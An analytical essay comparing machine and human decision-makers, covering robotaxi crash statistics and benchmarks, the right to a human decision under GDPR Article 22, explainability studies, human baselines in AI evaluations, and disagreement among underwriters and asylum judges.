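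The main difficulty was deciding what to count as a crash. Americans generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then. About half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. But companies running automated vehicles had to report even incidents in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

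The researchers dealt with this by removing minor incidents from the companies' reports. They started with reports from 2021 to 2024 by Waymo, its rivals Cruise and Zoox, and others. After deleting duplicates and cases where the automation was off or no real crash took place, they had 736 crashes on public roads. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They assumed so if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. This left 22% of the 736. Waymo accounted for 89 of the remaining crashes, 64 of them in cars with no human supervising.

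The headline 68% reduction depends on those judgements. Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is about 1.3 per million, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. If the researchers had judged twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes to be reportable, the reduction would have been 36%.

Waymo's own newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (3, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers).

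Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human benchmark to account for them, whereas IIHS removed minor crashes from the machine's record. Without Waymo's adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive. If a city centre has 6 crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2, people who do a quarter of their driving in the centre will average 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving there should be compared with a benchmark of 5. This is reasonable, since Waymo would otherwise look worse for driving on more dangerous streets. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

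The results for individual cities show how much such choices matter.

| City | Difference in reportable crashes (IIHS) | Difference in injury crashes (Waymo) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark used by Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | +4% | −84% | 0.52 | 3.25 |

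San Francisco is Waymo's best city according to the company's figures but its worst according to those from IIHS, excluding Austin, where the IIHS sample was small. The two sources count different kinds of crashes over different periods, so their results need not match. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as a reportable crash may explain the IIHS figure. Waymo's 90% figure for San Francisco also depends heavily on the city's benchmark for human drivers, which is more than three times as high as Phoenix's. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix.

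Whether an automated fleet appears safer than human drivers can depend on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo rightly says that the fair comparison is with 3.3. A fleet with a rate of 2.5 would be safer than human drivers by that measure, but would appear more dangerous if it were compared with 1.9.

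Despite these problems, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver in these cities is strong. IIHS and Waymo treated unreported crashes in opposite ways and still found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%. Neither result is much evidence about other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

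### A norm without a crash rate

None of these figures shows whether Waymo's cars are as safe as a careful and competent driver. When Waymo studies how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with an idealised driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". But it has no crash rate for such drivers. Police may record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, and the same person may be attentive on one mile and not on the next. The result depends on who is in the comparison group, as it does with human baselines in tests of AI models.

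Waymo's cars would fall short of careful drivers only if those drivers had at least 82% fewer injury crashes than average. The available data don't exclude this. The Department for Transport cites a finding that human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded on British roads in 2020. But careful drivers make some of those errors too, and careless drivers sometimes hit careful ones, so careful drivers' crash rate is probably not that low. Waymo's cars therefore probably meet the standard on injury crashes, though this has been inferred rather than measured.

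Regulators who use a norm instead of a crash rate give up a measurable figure, but they can apply the norm to a single event. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman about 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. That adds one injury crash to a crash rate, but it also breaks the norm, because a careful and competent driver would not have done it. A norm also covers bad driving that causes no crash. Streetsblog USA criticizes the IIHS study for leaving out Waymo cars that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

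A standard based on how people should drive doesn't fall when they drive worse. If more people started texting at the wheel, the average crash rate would rise, and a machine judged against that average could pass more easily without having improved. The law would still require drivers to watch the road.

Regulators can combine a norm with measured performance by using the norm to choose whose record to measure. The tenth principle of the British draft does this for any comparison between a vehicle and human drivers. The data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the rules. This is the right comparison group, but regulators can't calculate its crash rate until someone finds a way to count the miles it drives.

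### The cost of waiting

The main argument against a higher bar is that it keeps vehicles off the road that would already save lives. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and that automated cars are 20% safer and could take over a tenth of the driving. Allowing them would save

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20

lives a year. If the government held out for five years until cars were 50% safer, 100 people would die who might have lived.

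This assumes that the cars replace average drivers and that they improve equally fast whatever the rules require. If manufacturers who met the lower bar then stopped at 30% safer, and automated cars eventually did half the driving, the missing improvement would lead to 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 additional deaths every year, as many as the lower bar had prevented in five years.

How companies would respond to a higher standard is largely guesswork. Respondents told the Department for Transport that it would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market. One added that it might produce cars so cautious that they annoyed other road users. The department accepts that delay would postpone the safety benefits but does not estimate how many lives are at stake. If Waymo's American results carried over to Britain, its cars would meet a standard well above the average, though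 proving this might take longer. Such a standard would exclude weaker competitors, whose cars would save fewer lives per mile.

Britain could also start at equivalence and raise the standard later, as some respondents suggested. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can revise the statement once it is in force, and a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects. This approach would put safer cars on the road early and still give manufacturers a reason to improve them, provided ministers were willing to tighten the rule after companies had invested on the basis of the old one.

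A low safety standard can also cause delays, because automated cars save nobody if people refuse to ride in them. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 36.8% of respondents were willing to use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share was 56.5% for a slightly safer vehicle and about three quarters for a much safer one. Survey answers are a weak guide to what people will do when a cheap robotaxi is available, but these results give companies a commercial reason to make vehicles safer than the law requires.

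## The view that a human decision has value beyond its accuracy

People who argue about self-driving cars all want fewer crashes but disagree about how large a reduction to demand. People may disagree about a prison sentence even when they accept the same forecasts, because they want the sentence to serve different purposes.

A prisoner who asks for early release may want people to decide, even if a formula puts the chance of another offence at 30% and no parole board would estimate it better. If the board refuses for a bad reason, others can question its members, criticise them and eventually replace them. The members can explain what worries them, listen to the prisoner's answer and change their minds. They can show mercy to someone who is dying. They can also treat the prisoner as an individual rather than as a member of a group in which 30% reoffend.

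None of this has to make the decision more accurate. A court that convicted people by tossing a coin would wrong even the guilty, but perhaps only because coins are unreliable. A better test is to imagine a machine that always convicts the right people but never hears them or explains its decisions. Anyone who would still object to it believes that a human decision has some value beyond its accuracy.

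### How automation can change the question

Solove and Matsumi accept that people often decide badly, but they reject the argument that machines are therefore better, which they call the "Awful Human Argument". In their view, a machine makes a different decision, rather than just the same one with fewer mistakes, because it gives more weight to the measurable parts of the question.

A law school, for example, wants good students but may have no agreed definition of one. The designers of an admissions algorithm might set it to select applicants who are likely to pass the bar exam on the first attempt and find a well-paid job. That target would disadvantage people who will pass on the second attempt, as well as future journalists, politicians and public-interest lawyers. The algorithm could predict these outcomes very accurately and still admit the wrong students.

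Whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but the right length of a sentence depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm's estimate of the risk of reoffending doesn't settle how much that risk should count. The sentence also affects the risk, through training in prison, the company of other inmates and the chance of a job afterwards. A risk score can therefore make reoffending look like a fixed trait of the defendant when it depends partly on the sentence the judge chooses.

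People also replace hard questions with easy numbers. Solove and Matsumi mention the magazine rankings of American law schools, which are popular because they make a complicated choice look simple. An admissions office that rejects everyone below a certain test score has narrowed its question, even if no machine is involved. The argument therefore applies to narrow targets whether people or machines use them. It is strongest against risk scores, which can't work without a target.

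Machines can also now process more than numbers. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for generative AI to read the hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment appeals and recommend a ruling. Such a system could take account of a claimant's story, which a points formula can't. Someone would still have to decide what the benefit is for and how much sympathy the rules allow.

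### What Article 22 grants

Several governments have responded to such worries by endorsing a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* (2026) distinguishes three forms: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of automated decisions, and a right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some version.

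The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The official text on EUR-Lex gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right covers decisions by companies and by many public bodies. It does not apply if

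- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An online lender could let software refuse a loan, for example, as long as the applicant can ask an employee to review the refusal. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law, so a benefits claimant may have a weaker guarantee of human intervention than a borrower. Decisions under any of the exceptions can use sensitive data, such as health records, only on narrower grounds.

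Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports guidance from an EU advisory body that meaningful human review takes a decision outside Article 22. But the GDPR doesn't explain how to judge the quality of the review. Nevada planned to have a human referee review and sign each ruling, but also to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who had not attended the hearing could hardly check a long transcript in that time. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds separate requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems.

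In 1978, France restricted the use of automated personality profiles in court and official decisions, and a 1995 EU directive required member states to create a right much like Article 22 of the GDPR. Huq found little sign that either had much effect.

The European Commission recently proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. An early compromise between member states dropped that change, and the campaign group EDRi welcomed its removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. Article 22 is still in force in the EU, but Britain has replaced it in its own version of the GDPR, as EdLaw notes in *Automated individual decision-making*.

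### Huq's case against the right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He disputes the argument that human decisions show more respect, because an official in a busy court or welfare office may rank people in a hurry, take a dislike to them or air their failings in public. Some claimants might find a machine less humiliating. Huq also cites users of an automated therapist who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

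Huq argues that mercy is no better as a basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. This seems too quick, since a prisoner with no right to mercy might still have a right to ask for it from someone who can grant it.

Huq's discussion of individual treatment is more persuasive. If a laptop's screen is blue nine tenths of the time, its owner, who is out, might believe that it is blue now because it usually is. A friend might believe the same thing because she is looking at the screen, and only her belief depends on what it is showing at that moment. If they turn out to be wrong, the owner can put it down to bad luck, but the friend has reason to have her eyes tested.

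We usually want evidence like the friend's before we blame someone for a past act. Forecasts are different. Nobody can observe what a prisoner will do next year, so a parole board also has to rely on what similar people have done, even if its members call this experience. A machine can use evidence about one individual, such as a photograph, while an official can rely on a stereotype. So how far the state treats someone as an individual depends on the evidence as well as on who decides.

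Huq's most important objection is that human review can add mistakes. Supporters of review often start with people like Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq replies that people with bad claims will appeal too, and that reviewers can't always tell good claims from bad ones.

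Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Forty of those 100 claimants appeal, and reviewers correctly approve 30 of them. But 180 of the 900 claimants whom the machine rightly refused also appeal, and reviewers wrongly approve 36 of them. The reviewers have corrected 30 mistakes and made 36 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 106.

Whether this makes the system worse depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly refusing a needy family is twice as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, the total harm falls from 2 × 100 = 200 to

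2 × 70 + 36 = 176

Huq rightly says that reversing a correct refusal has costs, since the money could have gone to someone in need. But just counting errors can't show that appeals do more harm than good. Huq is also right that a mistake alone does not prove that the state has wronged anyone, since criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting the innocent, but those courts also hear appeals.

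Some evidence supports Huq's worry. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from what Huq calls a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Wider differences do not prove that sentences got worse, because judges may have been responding to facts that the guidelines left out. Huq doubts this explanation, and the findings on race are hard to reconcile with it.

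Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the machine should not rely on flawed data and should meet common industry standards. It should also respect privacy, equality and due process, though Huq leaves the details for later work. If a faulty database harmed Taylor, the agency should fix the database for everyone instead of relying on each victim to find a helpful official. This is a good reason to audit the system, but Taylor would still need somewhere to live while the agency repaired it. The agency can also learn about faults from complaints.

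The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's conclusion. But Huq concedes that machines should not decide when there is nothing suitable for them to predict or when the decision has an ethical element. Solove and Matsumi quote the second limit with approval and disagree with Huq mainly about how many decisions it covers. Huq sees bail largely as a question of prediction, but someone who thinks every bail decision includes choosing an acceptable risk will want a person to decide.

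### Whether people explain themselves better

A person who loses a benefit or is turned down for a job usually wants to know why, and people seem better able than machines to explain their decisions. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court refuses to hear a case without explanation. Huq adds that a machine's designers also have reasons, which they build into the system before it makes any decisions. But knowing why an agency chose the factors its system uses doesn't tell a claimant which of them led to her claim being rejected.

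People may also overestimate how well they understand human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues. Online participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending, looked for disease in a scan or used video interviews to choose whom to hire. In all three cases, participants thought they understood the human's process better than the algorithm's.

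The researchers asked another group to explain the process before rating how well they understood it. Ratings fell for both decision-makers, but more for the human expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know about it, so the larger fall suggests that people had overestimated their understanding of the human expert's process more than of the other.

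Two further experiments tested where the illusion comes from. Participants who read that even non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending felt that they understood the expert better, but their sense of understanding the algorithm did not change. Others felt that they understood a radiologist less after thinking about how they differed from one. The same exercise had no effect for an algorithm. People apparently imagine how they would decide and assume that the expert decides in much the same way.

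These ratings measure how well people think they understand a process, not how good the expert's reasons are. An explanation can describe what caused a decision, or it can show that the decision was justified. A judge in a bad mood may write sound reasons for a sentence without knowing that the mood affected its length. An appeal court can check those reasons against the law without knowing about the mood, and it could check reasons drafted by a machine in the same way. Besides giving reasons, a judge can reconsider them if the defendant shows that one is mistaken, provided the judge knows the case well enough to understand the objection.

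Philosophers disagree about whether machine decisions need more explanation than human ones. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They say we accept a person's account of their aims and beliefs without asking how their brain produced the decision, so we should accept a similar account from a machine. Bonezzi and colleagues likewise warn that stricter rules for algorithms may harm society if the algorithms are more accurate. Young replies that much depends on whether they are, and that clear evidence of greater accuracy would do more to win public trust. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

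It makes practical sense to hold a machine that handles thousands of cases to a higher standard than one official, because its mistakes may affect far more people and it can be easier to examine. An auditor can rerun a refused claim with one fact changed and see whether the result changes, but nobody can make a judge hear the same case afresh with a defendant of another race. Still, a patient might sensibly choose an unexplained reading of a scan if it is more likely to be right. A prisoner has less reason to accept an unexplained refusal of parole, because no later test will show whether it was just.

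### What people prefer

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked more than 4,000 Americans whether they would rather have a human or an algorithm make a decision about them. Each person read about one of four decisions: a coffee shop gift card, a fine for a civil traffic offence, a bank loan or a place in a trial of a promising treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm, described the advantages of both and let people switch.

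When error rates were unknown and everything else was equal, 65% of people chose the human. That share was 60% when both had low error rates and 64% when both had high ones. But many people chose the algorithm when it was faster, cheaper or more accurate, and cost affected their choices even more than accuracy. People were slightly more likely to choose the human when the stakes were higher. Access to private information made no significant difference.

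Bambauer and Risch conclude that consumers prefer algorithms in a range of situations. A more precise conclusion is that most people prefer a human but will accept an algorithm in exchange for a practical benefit. Some of the initial preference for a human may be prejudice against machines. People tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the survey had assigned them, which suggests that many had no strong view.

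The survey did not cover criminal sentencing, so it provides little evidence of people's preferences when their freedom is at stake. Preferences may also change as people get used to machines. Huq suggests that what feels dehumanising today may seem ordinary to our children.

Acting on such preferences can lead to worse results. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look found defective pipes far less often. Accuracy was surely the right test there, since residents needed safe water and the decisions were about pipes, not people who might want a hearing.

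### A parking fine and a parole hearing

Parking fines are well suited to automation. The main question is whether a car was parked in a certain place without a valid ticket, and a camera may detect this better than a tired warden. The council can send the driver the photograph, the time and the rule, which explains the fine as well as most wardens would.

The evidence does have to be about the driver being fined. If nine in ten cars on a street had no ticket, fining all of them would be right 90% of the time. It would also be unfair to the tenth driver, and drivers would have no reason to buy a ticket if they were going to be fined anyway. The same problem arises in Huq's laptop example. A human warden who fined every car would be just as unfair as a machine that did so.

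Some drivers will have an excuse that the camera can't see, such as stopping to help someone who had collapsed. A council could list common exemptions in its rules and have people decide the rest on appeal. Drivers would lose little if a machine issued the fine first, and the council would still be accountable for its cameras. For most drivers, a quick, cheap correction is probably worth more than a human decision at the start.

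Accuracy also matters at a parole hearing, because a mistaken release can lead to a serious crime. The record of the prison psychiatrists in Burgess's parole study suggests that a board has no obvious advantage in forecasting that risk, so it should ignore a well-tested score only with good reason.

But the board also has to decide how much risk the public should accept and, in some places, whether the prisoner has served long enough. It can also lower the risk, for example by requiring treatment or arranging housing. The prisoner can correct the file, respond to the board's concerns and suggest other conditions. If a machine simply refused release at a 30% risk, it would apply someone's earlier answer to these questions without anyone considering whether it suited this prisoner. That might be consistent, but the people who set the threshold would never have to meet the prisoners they kept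 in prison.

Evidence about human error can greatly weaken the case for such a hearing. If the board makes up its mind before the prisoner speaks, the right to reply is worth little. If its written reasons hide the real basis for its decision, they are a poor guide for the next applicant. If it shows mercy mainly to people who resemble its members, that is favouritism. Solove and Matsumi argue that inconsistency can make human bias less harmful than a machine's uniform bias, but this does not help a prisoner who gets the biased panel.

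An error rate cannot show what a prisoner deserves, or whether someone should have to answer in person for keeping another person locked up. Evidence can only show how much harm results from requiring a human to decide. A human hearing might well be worth having if it led to one more violent crime for every thousand releases, but few people would accept it if it led to fifty more.

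## Which people set the standard, and how far they agree

A comparison of how much crime parole boards and a formula would let happen depends on which boards are measured. A careful board may do much better than a hurried one, and two members of the same board may vote differently on the same prisoner. If people differ enough, a machine can do better than one group and worse than another.

### Who takes the test

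AI researchers recruit people specially for their comparisons, so they can choose whom to test and how, but they often do this carelessly. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of large AI models, using a checklist drawn from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. They concluded that the baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to show reliably how people and models differ, although such comparisons are the usual grounds for calling a model "super-human". They recommend designing, running and reporting baselines more carefully.

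Many language model benchmarks are published without a comparison to people. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that presented such benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 32.4% of the articles included a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a small lead can look more meaningful than it is. On a test of 50 questions, a model that scores 86% has answered three more questions correctly than a person who scores 80%, and the order might reverse on another 50 questions.

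Even when there is a human baseline, readers may learn little about it. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, 49 of which had a human baseline. Only one report gave a time limit for participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. Someone who has ten seconds to read a chart on a phone will do worse than someone with five minutes and a large monitor, so readers of the other reports can't tell how demanding the baseline was.

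McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. They ask developers to state who the people in a human baseline were, how the testers recruited them, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison. They also criticize reports that call a model "above human average" without defining the level of expertise. This matters in biology because a model that knows more virology than the average adult may still know much less than a virologist. Their standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still test the wrong people.

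Burnell and colleagues want to sample educated adults at large, which makes sense for measuring general ability but not for most decisions about replacing someone. A sample of 500 adults might include no radiologist, so a hospital would learn little from a machine reading scans better than 99% of them. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that their tests can't replace testing a system in the setting where it will be used. A benefits agency would need to test its own officials, and a regulator applying Britain's standard for self-driving cars would need to test careful and competent drivers.

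### People with an AI assistant

The people in a baseline may also have help from a machine. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can build AI tools for businesses. The model has to question a simulated client, build a tool such as an invoice checker, and submit it for testing on new data. For the human baseline, two people attempted each of seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an AI agent that ran the same model without a person.

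| Tool to build | Lower human score | Higher human score | AI agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Records of customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answers from customer records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

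The agent beat the stronger person on one task, the average of the two people on three tasks, and the weaker person on four. With only two people per task, the result depends heavily on who happened to volunteer. The agent's averages also overstate its performance because they cover only successful attempts.

These scores measure what a person adds to Claude Opus 4.8, not how well people would do the job alone. People seem to add something, since they got 83% of the relevant requirements from the simulated client, while the best model got 65%.

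This is the right baseline for a company whose engineers already use such an assistant, because it describes the process that the agent would replace. But it will go out of date quickly, because a better assistant would probably raise the "human" score even if the same two people had not improved. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers usually restrict outside tools when they test people, so they know which ability they are measuring. Researchers who allow an assistant should at least name the version, as Srivastava and colleagues do.

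### The same file, several underwriters

Whom researchers tested would matter less if members of a profession generally agreed. The most direct way to check is to give several of them the same case. When insurance underwriters did this exercise, their figures differed by about 55%, which is the gap between two underwriters' figures divided by their average. If one quoted $7,250 and another $12,750 for the same customer, the gap would be $5,500 and the average $10,000, a difference of 55%.

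Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call such an exercise a noise audit and rely on it heavily in *Noise*. The result is striking because the underwriters had identical information and worked for the same company. It does not show that people in other jobs disagree as much, or which quotes were wrong, since nobody knows the right price.

In any test, invented cases may not represent the cases people meet at work, and people may handle them differently from real ones, as Auerbach and Sobel (2026) point out in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*. They are writing about public officials, but underwriters might also take less care over a file when they know that no customer will pay the premium, or more care because they know that someone will compare their answers.

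### Asylum judges in the United States

Real decisions avoid this problem, but usually only one person decides each case, so researchers cannot compare different people's decisions on it. They can still compare judges when a court assigns cases at random. Over many cases, each judge should see a similar mix, so large differences in their decisions must come from the judges.

American immigration courts are the best-known example of disagreement between judges. They must grant asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution on certain grounds, such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach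 a court, also differed widely. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer.

Luck in which cases each judge drew can't explain a gap like the one in Miami, where one judge granted 5% of Colombian claims and another granted 88%. The comparison covers judges with at least 50 Colombian cases each, and after 50 cases, a judge with a long-run grant rate of 40% would usually be within about 14 percentage points of it. If the two judges saw comparable cases, they must have disagreed about at least 83% of them, which is the difference between their grant rates.

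Auerbach and Sobel think the conclusions drawn from such figures are exaggerated. They object that the highest and lowest rates are a poor guide to typical judges, though even without those two judges the range in Miami was 71 points. They add that random assignment doesn't make all judges in a court comparable. Some may hear more cases involving children, and two judges who served in different years were never assigned cases from the same pool.

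Grant rates are also a poor guide to how far judges agree. Two judges who each grant half of their claims might agree about every case or about none.

Auerbach and Sobel therefore tried to estimate agreement itself. They took applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts and paired each case's judge with another who was in court on the day of the first hearing. They estimated how likely each judge was to grant asylum, given facts such as the applicant's nationality and language. They estimated that average agreement was between 62.7% and 88.4%. The figure depends on how similarly judges respond to evidence that the court's database leaves out, such as the applicant's testimony. If that evidence is as informative as the recorded facts and sways judges in the same direction, the estimate is 78.2%.

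Asylum decisions are not generally a lottery. In New York, for example, wide differences were concentrated among six of the twenty busiest judges. But an agreement rate of 78% still means that another judge would decide more than one case in five differently.

High agreement can also be cheap. In the Los Angeles court, judges granted only 8.8% of applications. Two judges who granted that share at random, without reading a single file, would agree

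0.088² + 0.912² = 0.84

or 84% of the time. Auerbach and Sobel refuse to adjust for chance, because real judges respond to the same features of a case and don't decide at random. That is a fair defence of their measure, but it leaves a court that refuses nearly everyone looking very consistent.

Their figure also depends on what counts as a decision. Only about 40% of the applications ended in a grant or a denial, and applicants abandoned or withdrew many of the rest. Auerbach and Sobel count all of these as "not granted", since an applicant may give up because of the judge. But some applications would have lapsed whichever judge was assigned, and these raise the agreement rate even though nobody weighed the evidence.

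The reasons judges differ are harder to establish than the fact that they do. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that a judge's sex and previous career both affected applicants' chances. Heyes and Saberian reported that judges granted asylum less often on warm days. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, describes the dispute over that finding, in which Spamann corrected errors in the study and enlarged its sample.

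### Panels of three in Switzerland

A court can reduce the differences by having several judges decide together. In Switzerland, panels of three usually hear asylum appeals, and software assigns the judges mainly by language and workload. Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig (2025), in *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions*, studied 1,739 appeals from 2007. The court doesn't publish individual votes, so they worked out each judge's leanings from the decisions of the many panels the judge sat on.

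If judges decided alone, the strictest would grant 4.6% of comparable appeals and the most lenient 34.7%. These differences follow party lines. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would grant 4.8% on average, and those from the Social Democrats 20.3%.

Panels make decisions more consistent, but perhaps less than one would expect. The chair writes the first draft and effectively decides alone in about 45% of cases. In autumn 2007, two men from Guinea without identity papers appealed to the same three judges. The panel rejected the first man's appeal. Less than six weeks later, with a different judge as chair, it sent the second man's case back for reconsideration.

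Hangartner and colleagues estimate that at least 8.4% of the appeals would have ended differently before another panel. This assumes that all the judges would rank the appeals' strength in the same order and differ only in how strong an appeal must be to succeed. If their rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 26.9%. The data can't show which assumption is right, but Hangartner and colleagues reasonably expect the truth to be closer to the lower figure, since judges probably agree about some of the merits.

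If the chair always decided alone, the lower estimate would rise only from 8.4% to 10.3%. The court could make better use of the panels by having all three judges each draft a decision independently, though Hangartner and colleagues warn that this would take much more work and might create a backlog.

### An average that governments can change

An agency that wanted to compare a machine with the average asylum judge would also have to choose a year. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), American immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% in August 2025. A machine that granted 30% in both months would have granted a smaller share than the average judge in 2024 and a larger share in 2025. Random assignment makes judges comparable with one another but doesn't make different years comparable, so part of the fall may reflect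 different applicants or new rules.

The government also decides who the judges are. Documented's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the New York immigration judges who granted asylum most often. In Switzerland, parliament elects judges roughly in proportion to the parties' strength, so a change in parliament can eventually change how judges there decide on average.

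Agreement is a goal to treat with care, because dismissing the judges at one end of the range makes those who remain more consistent, whether or not the dismissed judges were right. The immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky accepted that the disparities in *Refugee Roulette* were dramatic but cautioned against drastic responses, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not want quotas for judges either, and recommended better training and a stronger, more independent system of appeals.

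### When people supply the correct answers

Disagreement causes more trouble when human answers also serve as the reference standard. Suppose that doctors read scans for a disease that is either present or absent, and that each doctor is wrong about 10% of them, independently of the others. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

or 82% of the time.

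Now suppose that researchers treat one doctor's readings as correct. A second, equally good doctor scores 82%. A perfect machine scores only 90%, because it loses a mark whenever the first doctor is wrong. A machine that has learned to copy the first doctor, mistakes included, scores 100%. Any score above 90% therefore suggests that a machine shares some of the first doctor's mistakes.

Using the majority opinion of three doctors lowers the error rate to 2.8%, the same as for the three benefits officials described earlier.

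| Who takes the test | Score against one doctor | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another doctor | 82% | 88% |
| Perfect machine | 90% | 97% |
| Machine that copies the first doctor | 100% | 91% |

The perfect machine now does better than the copy, even though the doctor whom the copy imitates is one of the three.

The improvement depends on the doctors making different mistakes. Suppose instead that they all miss the same unusual form of the disease, which accounts for 5% of the scans, and independent mistakes on the other scans bring each doctor's error rate to the same 10%. The majority of three is then wrong in 5.8% of cases, and adding more doctors can never bring this below 5%. Yet any two doctors now agree 90.5% of the time instead of 82%, so they look more reliable even though each is wrong just as often as before.

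Researchers therefore need to know how independent a panel's members are as well as how often they agree. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used an AI judge to rate how far chatbots flatter their users, and checked it against five human raters. The AI judge agreed with the raters' consensus much more than the raters agreed with one another. This gap is not suspicious in itself, since in the table a perfect machine agrees with the majority 97% of the time while two doctors agree only 82% of the time. But one of the raters was Keough and three were relatives, so they may well have similar views about flattery. Keough discloses this and treats the comparison only as a consistency check.

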